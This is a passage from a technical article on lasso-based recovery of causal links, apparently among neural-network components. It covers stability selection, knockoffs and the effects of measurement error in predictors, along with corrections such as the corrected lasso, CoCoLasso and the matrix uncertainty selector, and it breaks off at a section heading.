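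The adaptive lasso depends on its first estimate. Ridge regression with a λ of 0.5 gives 0.39 for A and B and 0.37 for F, which makes the three penalties nearly equal, and F is selected again. Zou's proof requires a first estimate that converges to the true coefficients. Ordinary least squares provides one, but only if there are more measurements than components. For other cases he suggested ridge regression but did not supply a proof. Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023) faced the same difficulty in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, where they needed to identify which candidate variables directly affected an outcome. They point out that the condition can fail when a candidate with no direct effect influences one that has a direct effect. They used the adaptive lasso, but had to construct a special first estimate that works only if fewer than half the candidates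 have a direct effect.

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the l1 penalty. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, 2026) explains that the lasso tends to pick one member of a group of highly correlated predictors arbitrarily and drop the rest, whereas the elastic net can keep the group together. This is useful if two features are near-duplicates and we want to see both, but it doesn't remove F. The ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients of A and B further, which leaves more of A and B in the error for F to match, and no combination of the two penalties gives the right pair. Measurement error in the predictors acts like an added ridge penalty, so it makes this problem worse.

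**Stability selection.** Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running the lasso on many random subsamples, typically half the data each, and keeping only the predictors that it selects in a large share of them. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), they recommend a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9. If each run selects q of N predictors on average and the cutoff is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

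q² / ((2π − 1)N)

With 1,024 heads, 20 selections per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is about 0.5. However, *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that the bound assumes the false predictors are exchangeable, which roughly means that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. That is reasonable for heads in random masks but not for F, which the lasso selects in practically every subsample. Shah and Samworth later proved bounds without this assumption, but they cover only the selection of predictors that the lasso would rarely choose from half the data, which also excludes F. Near-duplicates can instead hide a true cause, because if two copies of it each appear in half of the runs, neither reaches the cutoff.

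Stability selection can do more if each component's penalty also varies at random from run to run. In some runs F then gets a large penalty while A and B get small ones, and F drops out. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this version, the randomised lasso, can find the right set even where the irrepresentable condition fails.

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) adds a fake copy of every predictor, called a knockoff. Each copy has the same correlations with the other predictors as its original, but the analyst constructs it without looking at y. The lasso runs on originals and copies together, and an original counts as a discovery only if it scores clearly higher than its copy. The number of copies that score higher than their originals gives an estimate of the number of false discoveries. F's copy has a correlation of 0.6 with A and B, just like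 F, so it is equally correlated with y and F has no advantage over it. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false links among those selected. At a level of 10%, a list of 100 links should contain no more than 10 false ones on average.

The knockoff guarantee requires a linear model and at least as many measurements as predictors. For attention heads, this means at least as many runs as ablating each head separately. The 8,551 sentences that Yin and colleagues recorded are also too few for 32,768 features. A later version, model-X knockoffs, works with fewer measurements but requires the joint distribution of the predictors. Nobody knows this distribution for recorded features, but the experimenter chooses it for ablation masks. If each head is switched on or off independently, a second set of random masks can serve as the copies without being applied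 to the model. Knockoffs lose power when predictors are strongly correlated, because each copy must then closely resemble its original, and the lasso has difficulty telling them apart.

**Pruning a long list.** Researchers can also let the lasso select too many components and remove the false links afterwards. Zhao and Yu report that running best subset selection on the lasso's choices found the right model in their simulations. In the example, any λ below 0.7 keeps all three components, and least squares on those three gives F a coefficient of zero. In a trained model, researchers can also prune by intervening. Overwriting F while holding A and B fixed leaves y unchanged, which shows that F has no direct link to y. In *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery*, Katende (2025) analyses the same two-step procedure for finding the terms of a differential equation. He proves that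 it recovers exactly the relevant terms if the first step misses none of them and the error in measuring each deletion's effect is too small to move that effect across the cutoff for relevance. The first condition rules out a high λ. In the example, the lasso selects only F when λ is between 0.7 and 1.2, so pruning leaves nothing.

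## What do errors in the predictors do to the recovered links?

The false links described so far arose when the analyst knew the predictors exactly. If the predictors contain measurement error, the lasso can return a false link even where the irrepresentable condition holds by a wide margin, and more data does not remove the false link. This matters mainly for regression on recorded features, since the experimenter knows the predictors in a planned ablation.

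The standard way to describe the problem is the classical error-in-variables model:

y = Xβ + ε

W = X + U

X contains the true values of the predictors, U the measurement errors, and W the values the analyst has. The outcome depends on X, but the analyst can only regress on W. In the classical model, the errors have mean zero and are independent of the true values and of the noise ε in the outcome. For now, we also assume that errors in different predictors are independent of each other.

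### Attenuation

Take a single predictor x with variance σx² and coefficient β, recorded as w = x + u, where u has variance σu². With unlimited data, the least-squares slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error leaves the covariance unchanged, because u has nothing to do with y, but it adds to the variance:

slope = β × σx² / (σx² + σu²)

If x has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.36, a true coefficient of 1 becomes 1/1.36, or 0.74. This shrinkage is called attenuation.

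Noise in the outcome does not bias the slope. It enters through the average of w × ε, whose terms are positive about as often as negative, so the average approaches zero as measurements accumulate. The error in the predictor also enters through the average of u², which approaches σu² instead of zero because squares are never negative. A larger sample therefore only narrows the confidence interval around 0.74.

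Rescaling the noisy predictor reduces the attenuation. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) shows that if the true predictor has variance 1 and the analyst scales the noisy version to match, the coefficient shrinks only by the square root of the usual factor, which is 0.86 here.

With one predictor, then, error can hide a weak link but cannot create a false one. With several correlated predictors it can do both.

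### An indirect link that looks direct

Suppose x1 drives x2 with a coefficient of 0.8, and x2 alone drives y with a coefficient of 1. Both x1 and x2 have variance 1. The analyst records x1 exactly but has only w2, a version of x2 with an error variance of 0.36. Least squares on x1 and w2 solves one equation per predictor:

b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.8

0.8b₁ + 1.36b₂ = 1

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of x1 and w2, and those on the right are their covariances with y. Without the error, 1.36 would be 1 and the solution would be correct, with 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. With the error, the solution is 0.4 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so the indirect link from x1 to y looks direct and almost as strong as the link from x2 to y.

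The regression uses x1 because x1 contains information about x2 that w2 has lost. When w2 is much higher than expected from x1, part of the excess is probably error, so a good prediction of y gives the excess less weight. Adding x1 raises the explained variance in y from 74% with w2 alone to 82%, so cross-validation favours keeping the false link.

Jerzak and Jessee show that when other predictors are present, the attenuation factor is the part of the noisy predictor's true variance that the others don't explain, divided by the sum of that part and the error variance. Here x1 explains 0.64 of the variance of x2 and leaves 0.36. The error variance is also 0.36, so the factor is 0.36/0.72, or one half. x2 loses half its coefficient, and 0.8 times the lost half is added to the coefficient of x1. The problem gets worse as the two components become more alike. If x1 drove x2 with a coefficient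 of 0.95, the same error would give 0.75 for the false link and 0.21 for the true one.

The same shift can hide a true link or reverse its sign. If x1 also had a direct link to y of −0.4, the regression would add 0.4 to it and return zero. If the link were −0.3, the regression would return +0.1. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague note that error in a single predictor generally biases every coefficient, including those of predictors without error.

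For the lasso, start with clean data. It selects x2 at λ = 1 and gives it a coefficient of 1 − λ. The correlation of x1 with the remaining error is then 0.8λ, which never reaches λ, so the lasso returns the right link at every λ below 1. With the noisy w2, the coefficient is (1 − λ)/1.36, and the correlation of x1 with the remaining error is

0.8 − 0.8 × (1 − λ)/1.36 = 0.21 + 0.59λ

This equals λ at about 0.51, and below that the lasso includes the false link.

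| λ | x1, clean data | x2, clean data | x1, noisy data | x2, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Most lasso software first scales every column to variance 1. With this scaling, the false link enters even earlier, at λ = 0.67, soon after the true link enters at 0.86.

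An analyst could keep λ above 0.51, but the lasso would then miss weaker links. Suppose y also depends on a third, unrelated component with a coefficient of 0.3. The lasso includes this component only if λ is below 0.3, and at those values it also includes x1. No λ therefore gives the right set, although with clean data any λ below 0.3 would.

Other methods of finding causes have the same problem. Many of them test whether the first and last variables in a chain are still correlated after adjusting for the middle one. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) examines such a chain with an error in the middle variable. Once error made up more than about a quarter of that variable's measured variance, the test no longer found the first and last variables independent. (In the example above, the share is 26%.) Algorithms that use these tests may then add, delete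 or reverse links. Larger samples can make this worse, because they let the test detect the small correlations left by the error.

In genetics, the extra link can lead researchers to reject the true one. To check whether gene A regulates gene B, they can use a DNA variant that affects A. The traditional test accepts the link only if the variant doesn't improve their prediction of B once they know the activity of A. *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data* (2016) describes a typical case with 300 samples in which A accounts for a third of the variance of B. The test rejected the true link whenever measurement error made up more than half of the variance in A that the variant did not explain. Measurement error can also affect methods that avoid such tests. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) points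 out that some of them assume each variable's noise is independent of its causes, which is no longer true of the measured values.

### Predictor noise acts as a ridge penalty

Keep the true values and the outcome fixed, and average the squared prediction error over all the measurement errors that could have occurred. Write xb for the prediction from the true values of one row and ub for the part due to the errors. The prediction error is then (y − xb) − ub, and its square has three terms:

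1. (y − xb)² is the squared error on clean data.
2. −2(y − xb)(ub) averages to zero, because u does.
3. (ub)² averages to σu² times the sum of the squared coefficients, because errors in different predictors are independent.

Halving everything to match the lasso's objective gives

average of ½(y − wb)² = ½(y − xb)² + ½σu² × (b₁² + b₂² + … + b_N²)

The last term is a ridge penalty, so a lasso on noisy predictors has, on average, the same objective as an elastic net on clean ones. The analyst didn't choose this ridge penalty and may not know about it.

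In the example only x2 has an error, so the penalty is 0.18b₂². The correct answer fits the clean data perfectly but has a penalty of 0.18. The answer (0.4, 0.5) has a fit error of 0.045 and a penalty of 0.045, so its total is half as large. A squared penalty is higher for one large coefficient than for two moderate ones on overlapping predictors. *Least Squares with Error in Variables* (Hirshberg, 2021) describes the implicit penalty as discouraging sparsity, whereas the l1 penalty is meant to encourage it.

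If x1 has an independent error of the same size, that error shrinks its coefficient too. Least squares then gives 0.24 for the false link and 0.60 for the true one. The lasso still includes the false link when λ is below 0.51, as before, because the correlation of x1 with the residual doesn't depend on how noisy x1 is.

The ridge penalty also changes the irrepresentable condition. As before, β contains the true coefficients, s their signs, C the correlations among the true components, and c those between one false component and each true one. Suppose the lasso has found exactly the true components, with the right signs. On clean data their correlations with the remaining error had to equal λs. The ridge penalty adds σu²b:

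C(β − b) = λs + σu²b

Solving this for β − b and multiplying by c gives the false component's correlation with the remaining error. It stays out only if

|c(C + σu²I)⁻¹(s + (σu²/λ)β)| ≤ 1

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without measurement error this is the old condition. If the true components are uncorrelated with each other, the expression inside the bars simplifies to

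(T + σu² × r/λ) / (1 + σu²)

T is the total from the old condition, and r is the false component's correlation with the outcome. The expression is a weighted average of T and r/λ, in which r/λ gets more weight as the error grows.

In the example, T and r are both 0.8, and the condition fails when λ is below 0.51, as expected. On clean data, having a single true cause guaranteed the condition unless a false component copied that cause perfectly. Measurement error in the cause removes this guarantee. As λ approaches zero, r/λ grows without limit, so the regression eventually selects any false component that is correlated with the outcome.

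### When noise helps and when it hurts

The weighted average can also be lower than T, so noise can stop the lasso from selecting a false component that it would select on clean data. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) derived these conditions in *2D Stability Selection* and used them to build a method that deliberately adds noise to the predictors.

Their main demonstration has 100 observations of 1,000 variables. Five of the variables are true causes, uncorrelated with each other. Four have coefficients of about 1.5, and the fifth has one of about 5.6. Ten false variables each have a correlation of 0.4 with each of the four weaker causes and −0.447 with the strong one, so T is 1.15 and the irrepresentable condition fails.

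Nouraie and colleagues fitted the lasso to 100 random half-samples. It selected the ten false variables in 47% of them on average, and the four weaker causes in 56%, so selection frequency barely separated true from false. They then repeated the fits after adding independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the design matrix. At a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the lasso selected the false variables in only 9% of half-samples, and from 0.75 upwards in at most 4%. It selected the weaker causes in 54% to 62% of half-samples for noise up to 0.4, but in 29% at 0.75 and 4% at 3. Their method, 2D Stability Selection, ranks variables by their selection frequency averaged over several noise levels and cuts the ranking at its largest gap.

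Noise helps here because it shrinks coefficients differently from the l1 penalty. When the true causes are uncorrelated, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each coefficient, so its remaining error contains all five causes in equal parts. The false variables correlate strongly with this mixture because they correlate positively with four of the five causes. Noise shrinks each coefficient in proportion to its size, which leaves mostly the strong cause in the remaining error. The false variables correlate negatively with that cause, so the two effects offset each other. In the formula, r/λ is about −0.3, and the average falls below 1 once the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.34.

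The randomness of the noise turned out not to matter. In a second design, Nouraie and colleagues compared stability selection with the lasso, the same procedure with added noise, and stability selection with an ordinary elastic net. With 400 observations and one false variable, these selected it in 73%, 5% and 2% of 200 simulated datasets. The elastic net also found exactly the right set more often than the noise did:

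| Exactly the right set | Lasso | Lasso with added noise | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 observations, 1 false variable | 21% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 400 observations, 1 false variable | 26.5% | 68% | 79.5% |
| 400 observations, 5 false variables | 0.5% | 8.5% | 78% |

With only 200 observations, noise still kept the false variable out, but it usually lost some of the weaker true ones as well.

None of this helps with component F from the previous section, because an extra ridge penalty makes F harder to keep out. Nouraie and colleagues tested a similar design, in which two correlated causes had positive effects and a false variable was positively related to both. The lasso recovered the right pair in 34% to 45% of fits without noise. With noise, the best result was 32% for 25 observations, 2% for 1,000 and practically zero for 2,000 or more.

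Noise in the predictors can also harm recovery when the lasso already works well on clean data. In a third design, which satisfied the irrepresentable condition on clean data, the lasso succeeded in about 80% of fits. With 500 observations, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 reduced this to about 57%, although the new condition still held. The errors also add noise to the regression. Since X = W − U, the outcome equals Wβ + ε − Uβ, and the extra term −Uβ has a variance of σu² times the sum of the squared true coefficients. That sum was about 21 in this design.

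Measurement error already in the data works the same way as noise added on purpose. In another test with 200 observations, the lasso included a false variable among its first five selections in 61% of half-samples when the data were clean. When the data contained errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 or more, it did so in at most 2%. An analyst can't rely on this effect, because the true causes and their effects are unknown, and they determine whether error keeps a false variable out or lets it in.

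### How the uncorrected lasso performs

Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, studied what happens when an analyst runs the lasso on W as if it were X. They proved that if λ falls to zero as data accumulate, the estimates converge to

(covariance of W)⁻¹ × (covariance of X) × β

On clean data, the two covariance matrices are equal and cancel, leaving β. In the example with x1 and x2, the formula gives 0.4 and 0.5, so the lasso has the same bias as least squares.

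Sørensen and colleagues also worked out when the uncorrected lasso selects the right predictors. The first condition is the irrepresentable condition, with correlations taken from W instead of X. The second is that measurement error must not leave any false predictor correlated with the part of the outcome that the true predictors fail to explain. In the example this leftover correlation is 0.21, the constant in the formula for x1. If both conditions hold and the true coefficients are larger than the bias caused by the error, the probability of selecting the right predictors tends to one as the sample grows. They argue that the second condition is also essentially necessary in large samples. For errors that are independent across predictors, it essentially requires the false predictors to be uncorrelated with the true ones, which will rarely be the case for recorded features.

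Errors in the predictors can also make the lasso miss weak links. To guarantee that it misses no true predictor, λ has to exceed a bound on the combined noise ε − Uβ, and the smallest effect that the lasso is sure to detect rises in proportion to λ. More data reduces the contribution of ε to this bound but not the contribution of U.

Their simulations used 100 observations of 500 predictors. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the outcome had very little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They chose λ by cross-validation. The predictors were independent in half of the settings below and formed ten blocks of 50 in the other half, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours within a block. The counts are averages over 200 simulations.

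| True predictors | Error variance | Independent: true found | Independent: false selected | Blocks: true found | Blocks: false selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 24.8 | 4.0 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.8 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 28.0 | 6.4 | 43.9 |

The lasso found most of the true predictors, but false ones outnumbered them by at least four to one. Cross-validation accounts for some of the false ones, since it tends to select too many predictors even on clean data. There was no error-free run to show how many more measurement error added. However, a version of the lasso that corrects for the error selected 24% to 74% fewer false predictors across all settings, which suggests that the error accounts for a good part of them. Doubling the error variance did not increase the number of false selections when the predictors were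 independent. When they were correlated in blocks, the number rose slightly, though by little more than the chance variation between simulations. The theory predicts this difference, because only independent predictors satisfy the second condition.

### Errors that are not classical

All of this assumes that the errors are independent of each other, of the outcome's noise and of the true values. Other kinds of error can do more or less harm.

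**Errors correlated across predictors.** If the errors have the same correlations as the true values, every coefficient shrinks by the same factor and no false link appears. In the example, giving x1 and x2 errors with a variance of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.8 gives coefficients of 0 and 0.74. If x1 and x2 are unrelated, the same errors create a false link. Least squares gives −0.16 for x1 and 0.77 for x2, and the lasso includes the false link when λ is below 0.17. The recorded x1 helps the regression only because its error is correlated with the error in the recorded x2, so the regression can use it to subtract part of that error. Sørensen and colleagues found the same pattern when all predictors are equally correlated. Errors make their version of the irrepresentable condition harder to satisfy if they are more correlated than the true values, and easier if they are less correlated.

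**Errors shared with the outcome.** The outcome may itself be an estimate whose errors are related to those in the predictors. This happens in time series, for example, when one noisy recording supplies both. Hirshberg shows that the implicit penalty then pulls the coefficients away from zero, towards the values that best predict the outcome's errors from the predictors' errors. Suppose x and y are unrelated, x has variance 1, and the same error with variance 0.36 enters both measurements. The regression gives a slope of 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, when the true slope is zero.

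**Errors that depend on the true value.** Jerzak and Jessee note that results for non-classical errors are harder to derive and often require simulation. Some are harmless. If every recorded value of x2 is 20% too low, scaling the column to variance 1 removes the problem. Clipping is worse. Suppose x1 and x2 are Gaussian, and x2 is recorded exactly when it is positive but as zero when it is negative. When the recorded value is zero, x1 still helps to predict how far below zero x2 is. Least squares then gives coefficients of about 0.40 for x1 and 1.00 for x2. The false link is as strong as under classical error, but the true link keeps its full strength, so an analyst who checks for measurement error by looking for attenuation won't find any.

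## Can the regression be corrected for measurement error?

Measurement error acts like an added ridge penalty, so the obvious correction is to remove that penalty. This works if the analyst knows how large the errors are, but a wrong estimate of their size still leaves false links, sometimes stronger ones than before the correction. Planned ablations don't need this correction.

### Subtracting the error variance

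Errors that are independent across predictors change the least-squares equations only by raising the predictors' variances. In the example where x1 drives x2 and only x2 drives y, the error raised the variance of x2 from 1 to 1.36. Subtracting the error variance of 0.36 restores the clean equations:

b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.8

0.8b₁ + b₂ = 1

The solution is 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, as it should be. A lasso on the corrected numbers never selects x1 either. But suppose the analyst subtracts the wrong amount:

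| Variance subtracted | x1 (false link) | x2 (true link) | Lasso includes x1 when λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.36 | 0 | 1 | never |
| 0.54 | −0.80 | 2.00 | 0.09 |

Subtracting half the error variance leaves two thirds of the false link. If y also depends on an unrelated component with a coefficient of 0.3, the analyst has to subtract more than 0.24 before any λ gives the right set. Subtracting too much reverses the sign of the false link and doubles the true link. This affects the lasso less, since the lasso excludes x1 unless λ is very small.

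Errors that are correlated across predictors are harder to correct for, because subtracting the right error variances while ignoring the covariance can make a false link larger. In the earlier example, x1 and x2 are unrelated, but their errors each have a variance of 0.36 and a correlation of 0.8. Least squares without any correction gives the false link a coefficient of −0.16. Subtracting the two error variances but not the covariance changes it to −0.31.

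If all the variables are Gaussian, the recordings alone can't determine how much error variance to subtract. In the example they rule out subtracting too much, because coefficients of −0.8 and 2 would give y a variance of 1.36 when its actual variance is 1. But they would look the same whether x2 has no error and the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.5, or x2 has an error variance of 0.36 and the coefficients are 0 and 1, with different amounts of noise in y. More data would not distinguish these two cases.

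Rudelson and Zhou (2017), in *Errors-in-variables models with dependent measurements*, face the same ambiguity with many predictors. They can estimate the error from a single table of recordings only because they assume the total variance of the true values is known. In the example, someone who knew that the true variance of x2 was 1 could subtract it from 1.36 to get the error variance.

### More components than measurements

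Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data*, apply the subtraction to the lasso. Their corrected lasso minimises

½ bᵀ(G − S)b − bᵀg + λ × (l1 norm of b)

G is the Gram matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of recorded predictors. S is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, and g holds the average product of each predictor with the outcome. If S is zero, this is the ordinary lasso.

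With fewer measurements than predictors, subtracting S makes the objective non-convex and leaves it without a minimum. At least N − n independent combinations of the N predictors are zero in all n measurements. Moving b along such a combination changes no prediction, so G adds nothing to the objective. The subtracted S lowers the objective by an amount that grows with the square of the distance moved, while the l1 penalty grows only in proportion to the distance, so the objective eventually falls without limit. A regression on 32,768 features and 8,551 sentences would have at least 24,217 such combinations.

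Loh and Wainwright therefore cap the l1 norm of b. The cap has to be high enough to allow the true coefficients, which the analyst doesn't know. The capped problem can still have several local minima, but they proved that a simple gradient method gets close to the best solution once n exceeds a multiple of k log N. The error in the coefficients then shrinks in proportion to √(k log N / n), the same rate as for the lasso on clean data. In their test, the method reached the same answer from ten random starting points.

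*CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression* (Datta and Zou, 2015) avoids the cap by replacing G − S with the nearest matrix that could be a covariance matrix, meaning one in which no combination of predictors has a negative variance. The nearest matrix is the one that minimises the largest change to any entry. This makes the problem convex again, so ordinary lasso software can solve it.

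Datta and Zou also correct cross-validation. The held-out data contain measurement error too, so ordinary cross-validation favours coefficients that predict well from noisy predictors. They make the same subtraction and replacement for each held-out part of the data.

### Second measurements and added noise

The usual way to estimate the error variance is to measure the same thing twice. If the two errors are independent, half the average squared difference between the measurements estimates the error variance. Rerunning a network on the same text doesn't provide a second measurement, because it reproduces the same feature strengths with the same errors.

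A second recording can also serve as an instrument, which removes the need to know the error variance. An instrument for x2 is a variable that is correlated with the true x2 but not with its measurement error or with the noise in y. Instrumental-variable regression makes the remaining error uncorrelated with each instrument, rather than with each predictor as least squares does. In the example, x1 has no error and can be its own instrument, and a second recording of x2 is the other. The covariance between the two recordings of x2 is 1, its true variance, so the equations are the same as without measurement error and the estimated coefficients are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. If the two recordings share half of their error variance, the covariance is 1.18 and the false link of 0.27 returns. Every noisy predictor needs its own instrument, which is hard to arrange with thousands of features.

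In simulation-extrapolation, which Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague list among the alternatives to direct correction, the analyst adds more error, observes how the coefficients change, and extrapolates back to zero error. In the example, the coefficients of x1 and x2 start at 0.40 and 0.50. Doubling the error variance gives 0.53 and 0.33, and tripling it gives 0.60 and 0.25. Extrapolating with a straight line through the first two points gives 0.27 and 0.67, and with a quadratic through all three, 0.20 and 0.75. Only the exact curve gives the error-free values, 0 and 1. The analyst also needs to know the error variance to determine how far back to extrapolate.

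Neither method selects links on its own, because with real data the coefficients are almost never exactly zero. The analyst has to add a penalty or a cutoff.

### Working from a bound on the error

Rosenbaum and Tsybakov (2010), in *Sparse recovery under matrix uncertainty*, ask for much less. Their matrix uncertainty selector needs only a number δ that no error in the table of predictors exceeds. It picks the b with the smallest l1 norm for which every predictor's correlation with the remaining error is at most

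τ + (1 + δ)δ × (l1 norm of b)

where τ allows for noise in the outcome. The second term allows for the errors in the predictors, whose effect on the remaining error is at most δ times the l1 norm of the coefficients. With this allowance, the true coefficients always satisfy the constraint. Without it, they may not.

The selector may not return the true coefficients even when they satisfy its constraint. In the example, they satisfy it only if the allowance is at least 0.36 per unit of l1 norm. With an allowance of exactly 0.36 and τ = 0, the selector returns 0.22 for x1 and 0.43 for x2.

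Rosenbaum and Tsybakov remove such false links with a cutoff. They proved that this finds the right set of links if the predictors are only weakly correlated and every true coefficient exceeds the cutoff. The requirements are strict. With five links of strength 1, the theorem applies only if no entry is off by more than about 5% of a standard deviation, even when the outcome has no noise and the predictors are almost uncorrelated. The bound on the coefficient error also contains δ, so it doesn't shrink to zero with more data.

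If the errors also average zero and are independent between measurements, the remaining bias is much smaller. *An {ℓ1,ℓ2,ℓ∞}-Regularization Approach to High-Dimensional Errors-in-variables Models* (Belloni, Rosenbaum and Tsybakov, 2014) modifies the selector to use these two assumptions. The part of the error bound that more data can't remove is then proportional to δ² times the largest coefficient, instead of (δ + δ²) times the sum of all the coefficients. For five links of strength 1 and a δ of 0.1, that is 0.01 instead of 0.55, before multiplying by constants that the theory doesn't specify.

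An analyst who can estimate each predictor's error variance can remove the bias altogether. *Linear and Conic Programming Estimators in High-Dimensional Errors-in-variables Models* (2016), by the same three authors, does this with a conic estimator (named after the type of convex problem it solves). The method requires errors that are uncorrelated across predictors, but the analyst doesn't need to know the number of links or their total strength.

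### Accurate coefficients or the right links

Most of these theorems limit only the size of the coefficient error. Fewer results cover the support:

| Method | What the analyst supplies | When it provably finds the right set |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected lasso | Error covariance and a cap on the l1 norm | Under extra conditions, for additive errors |
| CoCoLasso | Error covariance | Clean predictors meet a strict irrepresentable condition, and links are strong enough |
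| Matrix uncertainty selector | Largest possible error | After a cutoff, with weakly correlated predictors and strong links |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Number of links | Predictors and errors independent across components, and links strong enough |

Loh and Wainwright bounded only the coefficient error. Sørensen and colleagues later supplied the support result for the corrected lasso. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one predictor at a time, always the one most correlated with the part of the outcome not yet explained. According to Rudelson and Zhou, it can work without the error covariance, but only when the true predictors are independent of each other. This does not apply to the noisy-mediator example, where x1 and x2 are correlated.

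The condition for CoCoLasso is stricter than the usual one because it must hold whatever the signs of the true effects. It applies to the clean predictors, so even a perfect correction can only make the lasso do as well as it would without measurement error. In the example with x1 and x2, the total is 0.8 and the correction works. Component F, whose correlations with two true causes totalled 1.2, would still produce a false link after the correction.

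### What no estimator can do

In the 2016 paper, Belloni and colleagues also proved a limit on every possible method, including those that know the error variance. They considered Gaussian predictors, errors and noise. Whatever the estimator, some set of k non-zero coefficients with a given length ‖β‖ leads, with at least a fixed probability, to

‖estimate − truth‖ ≥ c × √(k log(N/k) / n) × (1 + ‖β‖)

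where c depends on the variances and on how correlated the predictors are. The conic estimator comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

Measurement error adds the last factor, because stronger effects also bring more noise. Doubling every effect halves the relative error on clean data, but with noisy predictors, only more measurements can reduce it once the effects are large.

This limit concerns the accuracy of the coefficients, not the support. But the known guarantee for matching pursuit has a similar form, requiring every true coefficient to exceed a multiple of √(log N / n) × (1 + ‖β‖). This minimum is 2.5 times as high with 50 links of strength 1 as with 5 such links. Recovering a weak link is therefore harder to guarantee when the same outcome has many strong ones.

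### How the corrections perform in simulations

Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague simulated 200 observations of 5,000 predictors, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring predictors. The true predictors had a variance of 1, and the measurement errors had a variance of 0.75, which the analyst knew. The counts below are averages over 1,000 simulations.

| Method | 5 true links: found | 5 true links: false | 10 true links: found | 10 true links: false |
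|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso on error-free predictors | 5 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Uncorrected lasso | 5 | 29 | 5 | 24 |
| Corrected lasso | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| CoCoLasso | 5 | 40 | 7 | 31 |
| Matrix uncertainty selector | 5 | 10 | 5 | 13 |

The corrected lasso did almost as well as a lasso on perfect data when there were five true links, but it missed seven when there were ten. CoCoLasso found more of the ten than any other method that used the noisy predictors, but it selected more false links than the uncorrected lasso in both settings.

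Datta and Zou found the same trade-off with 100 observations, 250 predictors and three true links. When neighbouring predictors were correlated, CoCoLasso typically found all three true links, along with 10 or 11 false ones. As the error variance rose from about 0.6 to 1.6, the corrected lasso went from finding three true and three false links to finding two true links and no false ones. When every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.5, CoCoLasso found two true links and between 14 and 21 false ones.

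CoCoLasso's irrepresentable condition holds in both of these designs, with totals of at most 0.67 and 0.75, so correlation alone doesn't explain the false links. They probably arose because the simulations chose λ by cross-validation, which again selected too many predictors.

In a test by Belloni and colleagues, the conic estimator recovered about half of the accuracy lost to measurement error. The test used 300 observations of 50 predictors, five of them with a coefficient of 1, and an error standard deviation of 0.45. The estimator's typical coefficient error was 0.22, compared with 0.42 for a similar method that did not correct for measurement error and 0.03 for one given the true predictors.

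Correction without a penalty can fail completely. In another test by Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague, with 100 predictors and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, corrected least squares had a median prediction error of about 50,000, compared with 2 for least squares on the error-free predictors. The correction used the exact error variance, but only about 0.1 of each predictor's variance was not shared with its neighbours. With at most 500 observations, chance shifts the recorded variance of 1.75 by about that much, so subtracting the error variance could leave almost none of this unshared variance.

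All the methods in these comparisons had accurate information about the errors. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague warn that their recommendations assume the error covariance is known and errors in different predictors are uncorrelated. They list estimated covariances and correlated errors as future work.

### Dependent and heavy-tailed errors

Some recent work relaxes these assumptions one at a time. *High-dimensional log contrast models with measurement errors* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies predictors that are shares of a whole, such as the proportions of different bacteria in a sample. An error in one share changes the others, because they must add up to one. Taking logarithms turns errors that multiply the shares into additive ones, which a version of CoCoLasso can then correct. Tan and colleagues proved that this version finds the right set of predictors in large samples, but it still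 needs the error covariance.

Errors can also be correlated between observations. Analysts often respond by prewhitening, or transforming the data so that the errors become uncorrelated. Qiu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Errors-in-variables regression with estimated cross-observation covariance matrix*, show that when predictors are noisy, prewhitening doesn't necessarily make the estimates more precise, and that it requires more repeated measurements to estimate the error covariance well enough.

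*Rank-Based Sparse Regression in Principal Components Space under Measurement Error* (2026) replaces squared errors with a rank-based measure. The method's predictions are much more stable than those of least-squares methods when the errors are heavy-tailed (occasionally extreme). However, it assumes that a few combinations of predictors matter, rather than a few individual predictors, so it doesn't identify which components are linked to which.

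## How well has sparse regression recovered wiring that was already known?

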